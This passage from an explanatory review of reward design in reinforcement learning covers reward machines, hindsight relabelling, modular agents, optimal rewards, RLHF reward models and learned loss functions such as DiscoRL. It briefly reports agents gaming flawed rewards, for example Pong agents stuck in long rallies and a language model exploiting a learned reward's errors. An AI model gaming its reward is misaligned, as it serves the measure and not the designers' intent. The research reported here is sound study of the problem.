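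Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested a hierarchical agent, which learns a separate policy for each transition in the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It often learned faster at first but settled on a worse solution. On the running task it completed about 6 laps, because each policy was trained only to reach the next point as soon as possible. The robot arrived at full speed, overshot and had to brake, whereas the robot trained with counterfactual experience learned to slow down before the turn.

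The extra updates use computing time.

| Average run time | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual experience | Hierarchical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Crafting, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Coloured balls, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Coloured balls, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
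| Half-Cheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

On the ten crafting tasks, an ordinary learner could take about 38 times as many steps as a counterfactual one in the same time. That could matter in a fast simulator, though Toro Icarte and colleagues judged ordinary Q-learning hopeless on those tasks because the reward was so sparse. On a physical robot, every step takes real time, so the extra computation matters little. In the neural-network comparisons, the counterfactual agents also trained on larger batches, in proportion to the number of machine states. Some of their advantage may therefore come from more training per step, which an ordinary learner could have had too.

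### Counting a miss as a hit on another target

Counterfactual experience adds nothing when a reward machine has only two states, one for "not there yet" and one for "arrived". But if the task is to reach a goal that can vary, the agent can instead use its knowledge of how the reward depends on the goal.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their agent receives both the state and the goal as input. After each attempt, it stores the moves twice, once with the original goal and once with the goal it actually reached, and recalculates the rewards for the second copy.

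"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tests relabelling on a row of bits that the agent flips one at a time to match a target row. Every step gives −1 until the rows match. Suppose the row starts at 0000, the target is 1011, and the agent flips bits 2, 4, 1 and 2 again. It ends at 1001 and has received only penalties. Relabelling stores a second copy of the attempt with 1001 as the target, so the attempt becomes a successful example of reaching 1001. A deep Q-network without relabelling could solve the task only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it easily solved the task with 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ possible states.

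Relabelling would not help with the door with the 20-press code, because that agent can already enter any code and just doesn't know which one opens the door. Relabelling teaches an agent how to reach goals, but the designer still has to say which goal to pursue. The designer also supplies a test for whether a state meets a given goal and a way to name, for any state, a goal that it meets. For a box on a table, both require only the box's position.

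Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states brought some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. For sliding, this required choosing the substitute goals from positions the puck reached later in the same attempt, with four or eight substitutes per step. The lifting task also had human help, because half the training attempts began from one recorded state in which the arm already held the box. The team later found a way to train without this help.

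The same team tried rewarding the arm based on the box's distance from the target. None of the versions they tested solved any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. One reason was that these rewards penalised moving the box the wrong way, so some arms learned not to touch it. A more elaborate hand-written reward might have worked, but it would have needed more knowledge from the designer.

When the team moved the lifting policy to a physical robot, it succeeded in two of five trials. After the team retrained the policy with small random errors in the simulated observations, it succeeded in all five.

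An agent trained by relabelling can pursue goals it has never seen, but counterfactual experience alone does not give an agent this ability with new reward machines. Reward machines can, however, express tasks that a goal state cannot, such as "reach the office without breaking anything" or "keep running laps".

### One learner for each need

Many rewards are sums of terms, and adding them up discards information. An animal that feels better overall after taking a step can't tell from that feeling alone whether the step relieved its hunger or its thirst. A designer who wrote the terms separately can give the learner the value of each one.

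*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent has an internal level for each resource, and the ideal level is 5. Each level starts at 0.5, falls by 0.004 per step, and rises when the agent stands where that resource is plentiful. The agent sees only the nine squares around it and has one continuous life of 30,000 steps, so it has to learn while its levels are running down.

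One agent had a single deep Q-network. Its reward was the reduction in a combined drive, the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four shortfalls. The other, modular agent had four smaller networks, one per resource, and each network's reward was the reduction in the square of its own resource's shortfall. This agent added up the four networks' values for each possible move and usually chose the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

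Suppose a step raises the level of one resource from 0.5 to 1.5. The single network receives a reward of about 3.3, whichever resource it was. In the modular agent, the network for that resource receives 8 and the others receive about 0.

The single network performed better the longer its initial phase of random exploration, over a range from 1 to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each of the four networks helps the others explore: when the value of water dominates the sum, the agent goes to the water, and the food network gets data from squares that its own values would not have led the agent to. The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner. Halfway through some runs, the experimenters fixed one level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The single network lost control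 of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

Dulberg and colleagues tuned the discount factor for the single network and gave the modular agent the same value, which makes the result more convincing. But the four separate rewards do not add up to the combined one, so the two agents were maximising different totals as well as learning in different ways. This mismatch also matters for theory. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that only one of the earlier methods they review for combining separate learners guarantees the best policy, and only if the separate rewards add up to the overall reward.

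The group's follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), compared the two designs in a wider variety of simulated environments. Modular agents again explored without being told to and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept their levels stable as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes the last two results partly to the exploration and partly to more efficient internal representations.

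### Language models as authors of the structure

The task still has to be divided into stages. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) does this by writing the reward machine from a description in words and images. It also attaches a short instruction to each machine state. A program converts each instruction into a list of numbers, which the agent receives as input. Similar instructions produce similar inputs, so practice at fetching a key in one task can help with fetching a key in another. People can read the resulting machines and edit them easily. *RM-VLM* (2026) also starts from a task description in ordinary language and produces reward machines grounded in vision.

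Reward machines are efficient largely because they reuse event detectors. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes an agent that must reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle. Detectors for three colours and one shape are enough to specify this task and many others.

A language model can get the stages wrong, and if it writes them only once, people may never find out why training failed. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the agent's experience to correct the plan. A language model reads a game's manual and proposes skills, each with the conditions it requires and the effects it produces. For example, making an iron pickaxe requires a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and certain amounts of wood, iron and coal. A planning program puts the skills in order, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each. After the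 agent's first successes at a new skill, the language model compares the skill's description with what happened and revises it. It examines whole attempts, because an agent that started with too little iron may have found more along the way.

Training in stages could make an agent short-sighted, like the hierarchical cheetah. Zabounidis and colleagues address this by letting rewards from later skills count towards earlier ones, so an agent collecting iron learns not to finish with little health left and an enemy beside it. In a simpler version of the survival game Craftax, their agent collected a diamond in 88.2 per cent of attempts, 1.9 times the rate of the best competing method. In the full game, it reached the Gnomish Mines, an area that earlier methods never reached, in 9.1 per cent of attempts.

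The information in these plans came from the manual and the language model's pretraining, and the corrections came from the agent's first successful attempts at each skill. The method can also save the game where a new skill begins so the agent doesn't have to repeat the earlier stages, but this requires a simulator.

### Missed events, wrong stages and no stages

All the reward-machine experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect event detectors. A real robot's camera may fail to detect the cup in the robot's hand, in which case the machine stays in "No coffee" and gives no reward for a correct delivery. If a detector catches each event 95 per cent of the time, the machine will follow a chain of five events correctly in about 77 per cent of attempts. Toro Icarte and colleagues left open how an agent should deal with such errors and how it could learn the machine and the detectors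 together.

A poor division into stages can also rule out the best behaviour. In the office, a hierarchical agent goes to the nearest coffee station even when another is on a shorter overall route. An earlier scheme for the crafting tasks listed sub-goals in a fixed order, so an agent building a bridge could not collect wood before iron even when the wood was closer. A machine that accurately encodes the wrong task will also produce the wrong behaviour. If the designer forgets to include the decorations, the agent will learn to walk over them.

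Replay may not help even when a task has stages. Toro Icarte and colleagues built a second Half-Cheetah task in which the robot passes four markers on the way to a fifth, and only the fifth gives the reward of 1,000. Imagining that the robot has already passed the earlier markers does not bring it closer to the last one, so counterfactual experience adds few new rewards. Some robots trained with it reached the end in 120 steps, but the results were unreliable. The hierarchical agent, which received a bonus at every marker, needed fewer than 90 steps.

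Balancing a pole on a cart has no stages, and its reward depends only on the current step. Any such reward can be written as a machine with a single state. Replaying a move for every state of that machine adds nothing to the record the agent already has.

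## Why might the best reward to learn from differ from the goal?

Potential-based shaping and counterfactual experience both leave the task's best policies unchanged. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, dropped that requirement. A reward function normally both measures how well the agent has done and steers its learning. Singh and colleagues used a separate function for each. *Fitness* measures how well the agent did over its lifetime. The reward steers learning, and the designer may choose any reward that leads to high fitness, including a reward for things the designer doesn't care about.

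Finding the best reward is then a search problem, which later papers call the *optimal reward problem*:

R* = argmax E[F(A(R))]

R is a candidate reward function. A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, memory and settings. A(R) is the agent's history, meaning everything it observes and does over its lifetime while it learns from R. F is the fitness function, which turns that history into a single number. E is the average over chance and over the environments the agent might face, and "argmax" gives R*, the candidate with the highest average fitness.

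F scores the whole lifetime, so mistakes made during learning lower a reward's score. A reward that quickly leads to good behaviour can therefore score higher than one that leads to perfect behaviour too late. The formula also contains the agent, A, so the best reward for one agent may be a bad one for another. If one of the candidate rewards is fitness itself, R* cannot do worse on average than that reward. Singh and colleagues ran experiments to test whether R* does better.

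### Food, water and 3,240 rewards

The agent lives in a six-by-six grid, divided by walls into four connected rooms. One corner has food and another has water. These locations change between lifetimes but stay fixed within each lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating relieves hunger for one step and adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step.

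Each candidate reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 candidates. For each one, they trained Q-learning agents in randomly drawn grids and recorded the average fitness, using the learning rate and amount of random exploration that worked best for that reward.

| Agent's condition | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
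| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses 0.04 more per step when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Under this winning reward, drinking pays off immediately, whereas with a reward for eating alone, Q-learning has to learn the value of a drink from a later meal on the other side of a wall.

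Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and dropped quickly on either side. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps, so at 0.04 it avoids roughly 0.4 in penalties, slightly less than the 0.5 reward for a meal. At a penalty of 0.4, a drink would be worth as much as eight meals. Some candidate rewards kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents ate too little.

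The comparison was fair because the best fitness-based reward could also penalize hunger. When initial estimates are near zero, this penalty encourages the agent to explore. A reward of zero for hunger did very poorly.

Testing each candidate reward for just one lifetime would take 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues averaged over many lifetimes. The search showed that drinking helps in every grid and found a good reward value for it, but each new agent still had to learn where the water was. Such a search can be much faster. In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) used a gradient method to find an almost equally good reward for the same task in minutes.

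The reward that a search selects is sometimes unsurprising. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) searched eight rewards for the video game Pong, which differed in where the ball had to be for the agent to earn a point. When the goal was to win, the search selected a reward for getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, which is nearly the game's own score. When the goal was to lose, it selected a reward of zero everywhere, since an agent that learns nothing loses anyway.

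Using each state's true value as its reward can trap an agent in a loop, even though these values are what the agent is trying to learn. When Dabney and Barto tested this reward in a grid of three rooms, the agent did worse than with random negative rewards. It had found a loop of states with positive rewards and stayed there. The reward has the same flaw in the corridor with states 0 to 10. If entering a state earned its value, an agent in state 9 could go back and forth between states 8 and 9 for a return of about 9.5, whereas entering the goal earns at most 1. The same values worked well in Dabney and Barto's grid when they used them as a potential function, so that the agent was rewarded only for changes in value.

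### Short sight, poor memory and short lives

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) proposed a general explanation for these gains: a reward that differs from the goal can make up for something the agent can't do. They tested this with simulated birds in a three-by-three grid, where each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two.

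In the first test, the bird can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and it may need to look eight steps ahead to find a reward. A bird that looks four steps ahead often finds none, so all its moves appear equally good and it chooses at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for taking an action that the bird has not recently taken in the same square. The bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. This value is 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. With the bonus, the bird searches the corridors systematically. At intermediate planning depths, the best mix of bonus and worm reward greatly increased the number of worms eaten, and in some cases it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

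In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues report a version in which the bird can plan ahead without limit but sees the worm only when they are on the same square. The bird also doesn't remember which corridors it has checked since it last ate.

| Agent | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for worms only | 1.1 |
| Random moves | 60.5 |
| Best reward found (mostly the bonus) | 408.7 |

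The bird's model of the world predicts worms where it has found them before, but a new worm always appears somewhere else. A bird rewarded only for worms therefore gets stuck waiting in one place. The bonus makes it move on even though the model is still wrong, but it does not fully replace a memory. In longer runs by Sorg and colleagues, an agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate about 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the forgetful bird with the bonus.

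Potential-based shaping could not have stopped the bird from waiting, because waiting is the best policy under the bird's faulty model, and shaping does not change which policy is best. The effect of shaping also fades as the agent learns, but this bird has to keep exploring all its life.

A short lifetime is also a limitation. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent gets food by opening a box and eating on the next step, before the food escapes. The boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of its life, so nothing it does during that time can increase its fitness. The best of about 54,000 rewards penalized hunger slightly less when a box was half open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, so they already knew how to get the food when it arrived. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began to learn that boxes lead to food only after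 the food arrived.

Some of these rewards also work outside the environment used for the search. Sorg and colleagues built a grid with a dark room, in which the agent cannot tell two squares apart, and found a reward that penalises going where the agent's own model predicts poorly. They then used this reward in a different grid, where a fan blows the agent back. The agent ate 0.078 worms per step, close to the 0.081 with a reward tuned for that grid and more than twice the 0.034 with a reward for worms only. A designer can therefore sometimes run one search and use the resulting reward for several tasks.

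### What an unlimited agent would gain

If a reward that differs from the designer's goal helps only by compensating for an agent's limitations, an agent without limitations should gain nothing from it. Sorg and colleagues conjectured this, and *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) lists it among the known results about the problem. An unlimited agent that receives the designer's goal as its reward already behaves as well as its observations allow, so no other reward can lead to higher fitness.

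The planning experiment supports this. Once the bird could look eight steps ahead, the best reward did no better than the reward for worms alone. The bonus also didn't help at a planning depth of zero, where the bird ignores rewards and moves at random. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, reached a similar conclusion about human desires. They argued that a person who fully understood how the world works would have the most descendants by caring only about having descendants, but that for everyone else, evolution favors desiring food and sex for their own sake.

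"Unlimited" is a strong condition because it covers knowledge as well as computing power. The agent must already know what kinds of environments it might face. In the hungry-thirsty grid, an agent that knew the rules from the start would look for water even if its reward did not penalize thirst.

The argument also assumes that the reward depends only on what the agent itself observes and does. This assumption fails for the door with the 20-press code, because a reward for each correct press reveals something about the lock that even a perfect reasoner could not observe. A reward can therefore help an agent either by making up for its limitations or by giving it information it could not otherwise get.

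### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw the true reward. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on the model's output while new comparisons came in. If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the model gives to the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

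e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 73 per cent. If people choose the first clip more often than that, training widens the gap between the totals.

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks using human comparisons between pairs of clips. With 700 comparisons, which took three to five seconds each and less than an hour in total, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. They also replaced the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward.

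The answers all came from the true reward, so they could not have added information about the goal. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be slightly better shaped, because the model assigns positive reward to any behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. If so, the learned reward acts partly like a value function, and the agent gets credit for a good move sooner.

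Human judges can add knowledge of their own. People judging clips of a simulated robot called Ant were told to prefer those in which it was standing upright, and their answers trained it significantly better than automatic answers did. The hand-written reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that drives at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom scores. The judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences outperformed A3C, a standard algorithm that learned from the game's score.

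These were exceptions, and each result with human judges comes from a single run. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on automatic comparisons never caught up with those trained on the score. On Qbert, the agent with 5,500 human comparisons did not get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 labels cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

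The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When all of them came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. Some Pong agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

Developers now use the same method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, to train language models. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy is not enough. The reward model must also give clearly different scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce.

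Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*: the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, over answers the language model generates for a prompt. Suppose a language model gives answers A, B and C a third of the time each and almost never gives D. In truth, A is best, then B, C and D. Two reward models score the answers as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
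|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.00007 |
| Model 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 4 of 6 | 0.167 |

A basic policy-gradient update raises or lowers an answer's probability according to how far its score is above or below the mean. For A, this gap is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01 with Model 1 and 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.5 with Model 2. Model 2 is less accurate, but it pushes the language model towards the best answer 50 times as hard. Model 1 clearly separates D from the rest, but that doesn't help if the language model never produces D.

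The proof covers all of training, not just the first update. With low variance, the gradient is small and cannot grow quickly, so the language model changes slowly. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own score. For a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every answer, Razin and colleagues also proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one.

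They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences and built a sixth by moving its scores closer together without changing their order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained the language model with each reward in turn.

| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Reward variance |
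|---|---|---|
| Best separated of the learned rewards | 66% | 0.630 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward, squeezed | 100% | 0.111 |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the learned rewards even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training the order can reverse, because the language model begins to exploit the learned reward's errors. Across the rewards tested, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to make learning slow.

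High variance isn't enough either. Among four publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise as much. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a similar trade-off in robotics between rewards that are easy to learn from and rewards that match the designer's intent.

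Variance depends on both the language model and the reward model, so no single reward model is best for training every language model. In the experiments with public reward models, the best choice differed between language models. The best reward can also change as a single agent learns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) therefore has an expert adapt the reward to the learner's current policy. This expert already knows the optimal policy, which makes the method hard to use on unsolved tasks. Devidze also developed a version in which the agent designs its own rewards without an expert.

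### A repair for weak algorithms?

A sceptic could reply that most of these rewards only compensate for poor learning algorithms. The forgetful bird wouldn't need a bonus if it had a memory, nor would the short-sighted bird if it planned further ahead. Razin and colleagues' results partly support this view. If a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. The slow learning comes from the way policy-gradient methods use the scores.

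But the better algorithm may be impractical. In theory, *natural policy gradient* solves the problem of slow learning under low variance, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the language model. For Pythia-2.8B, that matrix has nearly 8 × 10¹⁸ entries. Improving the reward can also help more than improving the algorithm. Sorg and colleagues trained an agent to swing up a two-jointed pendulum, using a value function that divided the pendulum's positions and speeds into coarse or fine bins. Adding the height of the tip to the reward helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and often helped more than choosing a better resolution.

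Finding a good reward also takes computing power, which the designer could instead spend on a better agent. Bratman and colleagues account for this in their definitions. *Weak mitigation* means that some reward makes a limited agent do better than the goal itself would, regardless of how much computing power it takes to find that reward. *Strong mitigation* means that the agent still does better when the search uses part of the computing power available to the agent.

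Bratman and colleagues tested strong mitigation with programs that had a fixed amount of computing time per decision. One part of the program adjusted the reward, in some cases with the gradient method from *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis), and the other part planned with that reward. In several small tasks and in the board game Othello, this worked better than spending all the time planning for the true goal. The Othello result is stronger evidence, because they had designed the small tasks so that particular rewards would suit particular limitations.

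## Can rewards and loss functions be learned from many agents' experience?

The gradient method that Bratman and colleagues used to tune rewards works only for agents that plan. A planner acts on a new reward at its next move, so a program can directly calculate how a small change in the reward would change that move. When an agent learns by trial and error, the reward affects its behaviour only through training updates, so the program has to calculate how the reward changes the updates and then how the updates change the agent's later performance.

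### Two ways to improve an objective

*Meta-gradients* do this with calculus. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, derived the calculation for agents that adjust the probabilities of their actions directly. Their agent receives the task's reward plus an *intrinsic reward*, which a neural network computes from the current state and action. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and η for the reward network's. In the inner step, the agent updates its policy to increase the sum of both rewards:

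θ′ = θ + α × (G + λG_in) × ∇ log π(a | s)

G is the task return after action a in state s, G_in is the intrinsic return, λ is the weight on the intrinsic reward and α is the step size. Moving θ in the direction of the last factor makes action a more likely.

The outer step updates the reward network to increase the task return alone:

η′ = η + β × dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

Here J is the expected task return of the updated policy and β is another step size. The factor dθ′/dη measures how a different intrinsic reward would have changed the policy update, and dJ/dθ′ measures how a different policy would change the task return.

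Suppose an agent makes one choice, left or right, and has one parameter, θ. Its probability of going right is 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50 per cent at θ = 0. Going right earns a task reward of 1 a few steps later, and going left earns nothing. The reward network currently adds a bonus of 0.2 for going right. All the step sizes and weights are 1, and there is no discounting. The agent goes right and collects 1.2. At θ = 0 the last factor of the inner step is 0.5, so θ′ = 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the probability of going right rises to about 65 per cent.

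For the outer step, a small increase in the bonus would have raised θ′ by half as much, so dθ′/dη = 0.5. Expected task return rises with θ′ at a rate of 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. The product of these two rates is about 0.11, so the bonus rises from 0.2 to 0.31. If going right had led to a penalty of 1, the same calculation would have cut the bonus to 0.08.

An *evolution strategy* needs no such formula. A program makes small random changes to the objective, trains an agent under each version, and moves the objective towards the versions whose agents did best. Suppose an agent trained with a bonus of 0.3 scores 60 and one trained with a bonus of 0.1 scores 50. The estimated slope is 10/0.2 = 50 points per unit of bonus, so the next bonus should be above the midpoint of 0.2.

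That single outer step took two complete training runs. An objective with thousands of parameters needs many more runs, because each yields only one score. Meta-gradients give a direction for every parameter at once, but they require storing a record of every policy update being differentiated through. An agent may make thousands of updates in its lifetime, so researchers usually differentiate through only a few, which favours objectives that improve the agent quickly. Evolution strategies can score an agent after training of any length, and they also work when the objective is code with no gradient.

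### A reward learned during one agent's training

Zheng and colleagues learned the intrinsic reward while a single agent was training. In principle, the outer step needs a new episode played with the updated policy, but they reused the episode from the inner step and corrected for the difference between the old and new policies. Training the reward network therefore required no extra experience.

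Zheng and colleagues added the learned intrinsic reward to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and tested it on 15 Atari games with 50 million steps per run. The agents with a learned reward outscored plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than ten per cent on nine. They also outscored agents that received a small constant bonus for staying alive on every game except Space Invaders and Asterix. But the search for settings favoured the new method. For each game, Zheng and colleagues reported its best result from a range of six weights on the intrinsic reward and four values of another setting, while A2C kept its default settings. Trying all 24 combinations once would take 1.2 billion steps per game.

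Their experiments with five simulated robots are a cleaner comparison, because they did not tune the learned reward for each robot. To make the task harder, they gave the accumulated reward only once every 20 steps. After a million steps, the learned reward had clearly improved PPO's performance on four robots and worsened it on the fifth, Ant.

In another test, the agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone. They did about as well as agents with both rewards on three robots, worse on one and better on another. The reward network had learned from the same delayed lump sums, so it had no extra information about the task. It could only convert the lump sums into a reward at every step, which helps when it is hard to tell which of 20 actions earned a lump sum.

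### Knowledge that lasts many lifetimes

A reward learned from many agents can capture what their tasks have in common. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, returned to the optimal reward problem of Singh, Lewis and Barto, where a reward is scored by the agent's total success over its lifetime. They used meta-gradients to train a reward network instead of testing candidate rewards one by one. The network had a memory, so the reward could depend on everything the agent had done in its life so far. Each new agent started with a random policy and a new task, and inherited only the reward network.

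They could not differentiate through a whole lifetime of updates, so they cut the calculation off after a fixed number of updates and trained a second network to estimate the task reward the agent would collect in the rest of its life.

One of their grid worlds contains three objects whose values stay fixed during a lifetime and change between lifetimes. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. On average C is worth 0.25 and A is worth 0, but A is worth more than C in three lifetimes out of eight. An agent that always goes to C averages 0.25 per episode. An agent that tries A and C once each and then sticks with the better one averages about 0.40 per episode from then on.

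New agents trained with the learned reward learned almost exactly this strategy. It rewarded them for visiting A and C in the first few episodes and then for returning to whichever had been worth more, and it penalised visits to B throughout. In another grid, with a hidden goal, it rewarded agents for visiting new places only until they found the goal, whereas a standard novelty bonus kept drawing them away after that. In a third grid, the agent had to fetch a key before opening a box. Agents trained on the task's reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration.

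In the most striking case, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the agent for going to the currently better object. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted quickly after the swap.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the reward network's memory, so that it received only the current step, performance fell in every world. When they scored rewards by the return of single episodes instead of the long-term score, results were worse in the three worlds with objects, because an episode spent testing object A may end in a loss.

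These agents had an advantage over the ones they beat, which inherited nothing from earlier lifetimes, so Zheng and colleagues also compared their learned reward with two methods that pass on a policy. RL², which pretrains a network that keeps adapting its behaviour throughout each lifetime, did better than the learned reward because its agents could already find their way around. MAML, which pretrains a policy that can adapt after a few updates, did worse.

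The learned reward was easier to reuse in other agents. It still worked when Zheng and colleagues reversed the agent's controls or added diagonal moves, because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there. The policies from RL² and MAML performed poorly with reversed controls. The reward also worked for agents that used Q-learning, although the search had used a different algorithm.

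### From learned rewards to learned losses

Even when a reward is learned, a hand-written algorithm still turns it into updates. Searching for a loss function can change that step too. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft and colleagues, 2018) used an evolution strategy to find a loss for simulated robots whose properties varied between training runs. Agents trained with this loss learned faster than those trained with a standard policy-gradient method. *Meta-Learning via Learned Loss* (ML³; Bechtle and colleagues, 2019) used meta-gradients. Its search could use extra information about a task, and the resulting loss helped later agents that did not have that information. However, as Zheng and colleagues point out, ML³ cannot transfer its loss to agents with different observations or actions.

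Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, asked whether a search could replace even the basic concepts of the field, such as the value function. Their Learned Policy Gradient started without a definition of value, but the rule it found uses a form of *bootstrapping*, which means correcting one estimate using another, as the corridor robot does when it updates the value of square 2 from its estimate for square 3. The search used only toy tasks, but the rule also worked on Atari games. Oh and colleagues describe its performance there as "non-trivial", which is modest compared with the scores of the best hand-written algorithms at the time.

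### DiscoRL

Five years later, a Google DeepMind team with several of the same members scaled up this idea in DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). DiscoRL leaves the task's reward unchanged and uses a neural network, the *meta-network*, to define the loss.

Each agent outputs action probabilities, an ordinary value estimate and a list of 600 numbers with no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes a stretch of the agent's experience, including its actions, rewards and outputs, and returns a target for each output. The loss measures how far the outputs are from these targets, and the agent's update moves them closer. The program then estimates how well the updated agents perform and differentiates back through their updates to adjust the meta-network.

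The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. The 600 numbers can take on any role that improves its later targets. For example, a number that rises shortly before a large reward would help identify the moves that led to it. Oh and colleagues found that some of the discovered predictions forecast large rewards and others forecast how random the agent's choices will soon be. A standard value function predicts neither directly.

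The search trained hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. The first rule, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues froze it and used it to train new agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. For Disco103, they added both sets to the search. They tested both rules on three games that neither search had used: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon game; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

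DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than any in the search, and for very different kinds of observations and actions. Performance improved as the search used more experience and more numerous, varied and complex environments. This suggests that the information in the rule came from the breadth of its training, in which the search extracted what helped agents learn across 103 environments that people had designed.

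### Disco103 on small tasks

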